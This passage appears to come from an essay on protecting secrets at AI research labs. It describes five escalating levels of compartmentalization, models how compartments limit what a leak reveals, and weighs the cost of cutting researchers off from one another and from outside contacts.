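At level 1, the company has ordinary security, such as encrypted messages and reliable logins, but no compartments. Dr. Chen opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe. Any other employee, or a thief with one employee's password, could do the same.

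At level 2, the company shares sensitive research only with teams that need it. Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader, and that leader sends a summary of what she needs. No technical barrier enforces this, so it depends on managers' judgement. It may also concentrate knowledge in the managers, since they now handle requests that researchers used to settle among themselves. Many of the gatekeepers in the classic studies were supervisors, and this arrangement could make such people better informed and a greater leakage risk.

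Level 3 turns the informal groups into compartments with codenames, lists of authorized people and separate nondisclosure agreements. A member of the recipe team prepares a summary that leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system logs its transfer. The system would also raise an alarm if somebody tried to collect information from many compartments. The alarm could catch a spy, but an internal communication star who helps many teams might also set it off.

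At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so breaking into one does not open another. Two people must approve Dr. Chen's request, and her copy of the summary carries a hidden marker that would identify it if it leaked. Outside the office, staff need approval for foreign travel, must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and must submit papers and other public statements for review when these might touch on sensitive work.

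At level 5, Dr. Chen does not know who works on the recipe. Her request goes to administrators who can see where to send it but not its technical content. Two researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a removable drive. People in the most sensitive compartments work in only one at a time and may have to wait before moving to another. Under these rules, no gatekeeper could know about all of the lab's most sensitive projects.

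Dividing a lab into compartments limits what a leak reveals, even if it does not make anyone more discreet. Suppose all 600 people in the original example know the same 15 insights, and anyone who leaks gives away everything they know. The lab has a 99 percent chance of losing all 15 in a year. Now suppose it divides the staff into 15 groups of 40, each with two gatekeepers and one insight. The chance that somebody leaks is still 99 percent, but each insight has only a 25 percent chance of leaking, so the lab would lose about four on average.

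This calculation assumes that people know only their own group's insight. Researchers who eat lunch together or move between teams will learn more than they are authorized to know, and an AI assistant with access to everything could undo the separation entirely.

### The cost of keeping people apart

Compartments could prevent discoveries like the one Chris made at the Irish medical-device company, when he saw that a technique from one project would solve a problem on another. Under level 3 rules he might never have seen the technique, and under level 5 rules he might not have known the project it came from existed. He could not have requested it through official channels, because he did not know he needed it until he saw it.

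AI research may be especially vulnerable to this kind of loss. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the ban on working across top compartments is particularly challenging because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. For example, a new training method may work only with certain data, and a summary that leaves out the method's details might also leave out why.

Restrictions on outside contact could similarly damage the flow of knowledge into the lab. At level 5, researchers may have to live on site, cannot work on secret insights remotely, and may be unable to travel to some events. The framework would also restrict some insights to people with security clearances from a single country, which would exclude many foreign researchers. A lab that cut its foreign ties could lose some of its best sources, like the returning engineers in Allen's research.

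Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 1 and 2 to impose little burden, level 3 to impose a noticeable one, and levels 4 and 5 to change how an organization operates. The highest levels may also require government help and years of preparation, so a lab that waits until it is sure it needs them will probably be too late.

The experts disagreed most about measures that would seriously harm productivity, collaboration or the organization's culture. Whether they stressed the need for strong security or the harm it would do, they generally accepted both, but they differed over whether the protection justified the harm for a particular organization.

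Whether restricting contact is worthwhile depends on how much of its lead a lab would lose through a leak and how much the restrictions would slow research. Suppose a lab has one secret each year, and a leak would shorten its lead over competitors by six months. Reducing the chance of a leak from 99 to 35 percent would save an average of 3.8 months a year, so it would be worthwhile only if the restrictions slowed research by less than about a third. If competitors would discover the secret independently after three months, a leak would shorten the lead by only three months, and the average saving would fall to about 1.9 months a year. That saving could easily justify need-to-know sharing. Rules that stop researchers from combining their ideas would be much harder to justify, unless the lab also wants to keep a dangerous capability from people who could not develop it themselves.
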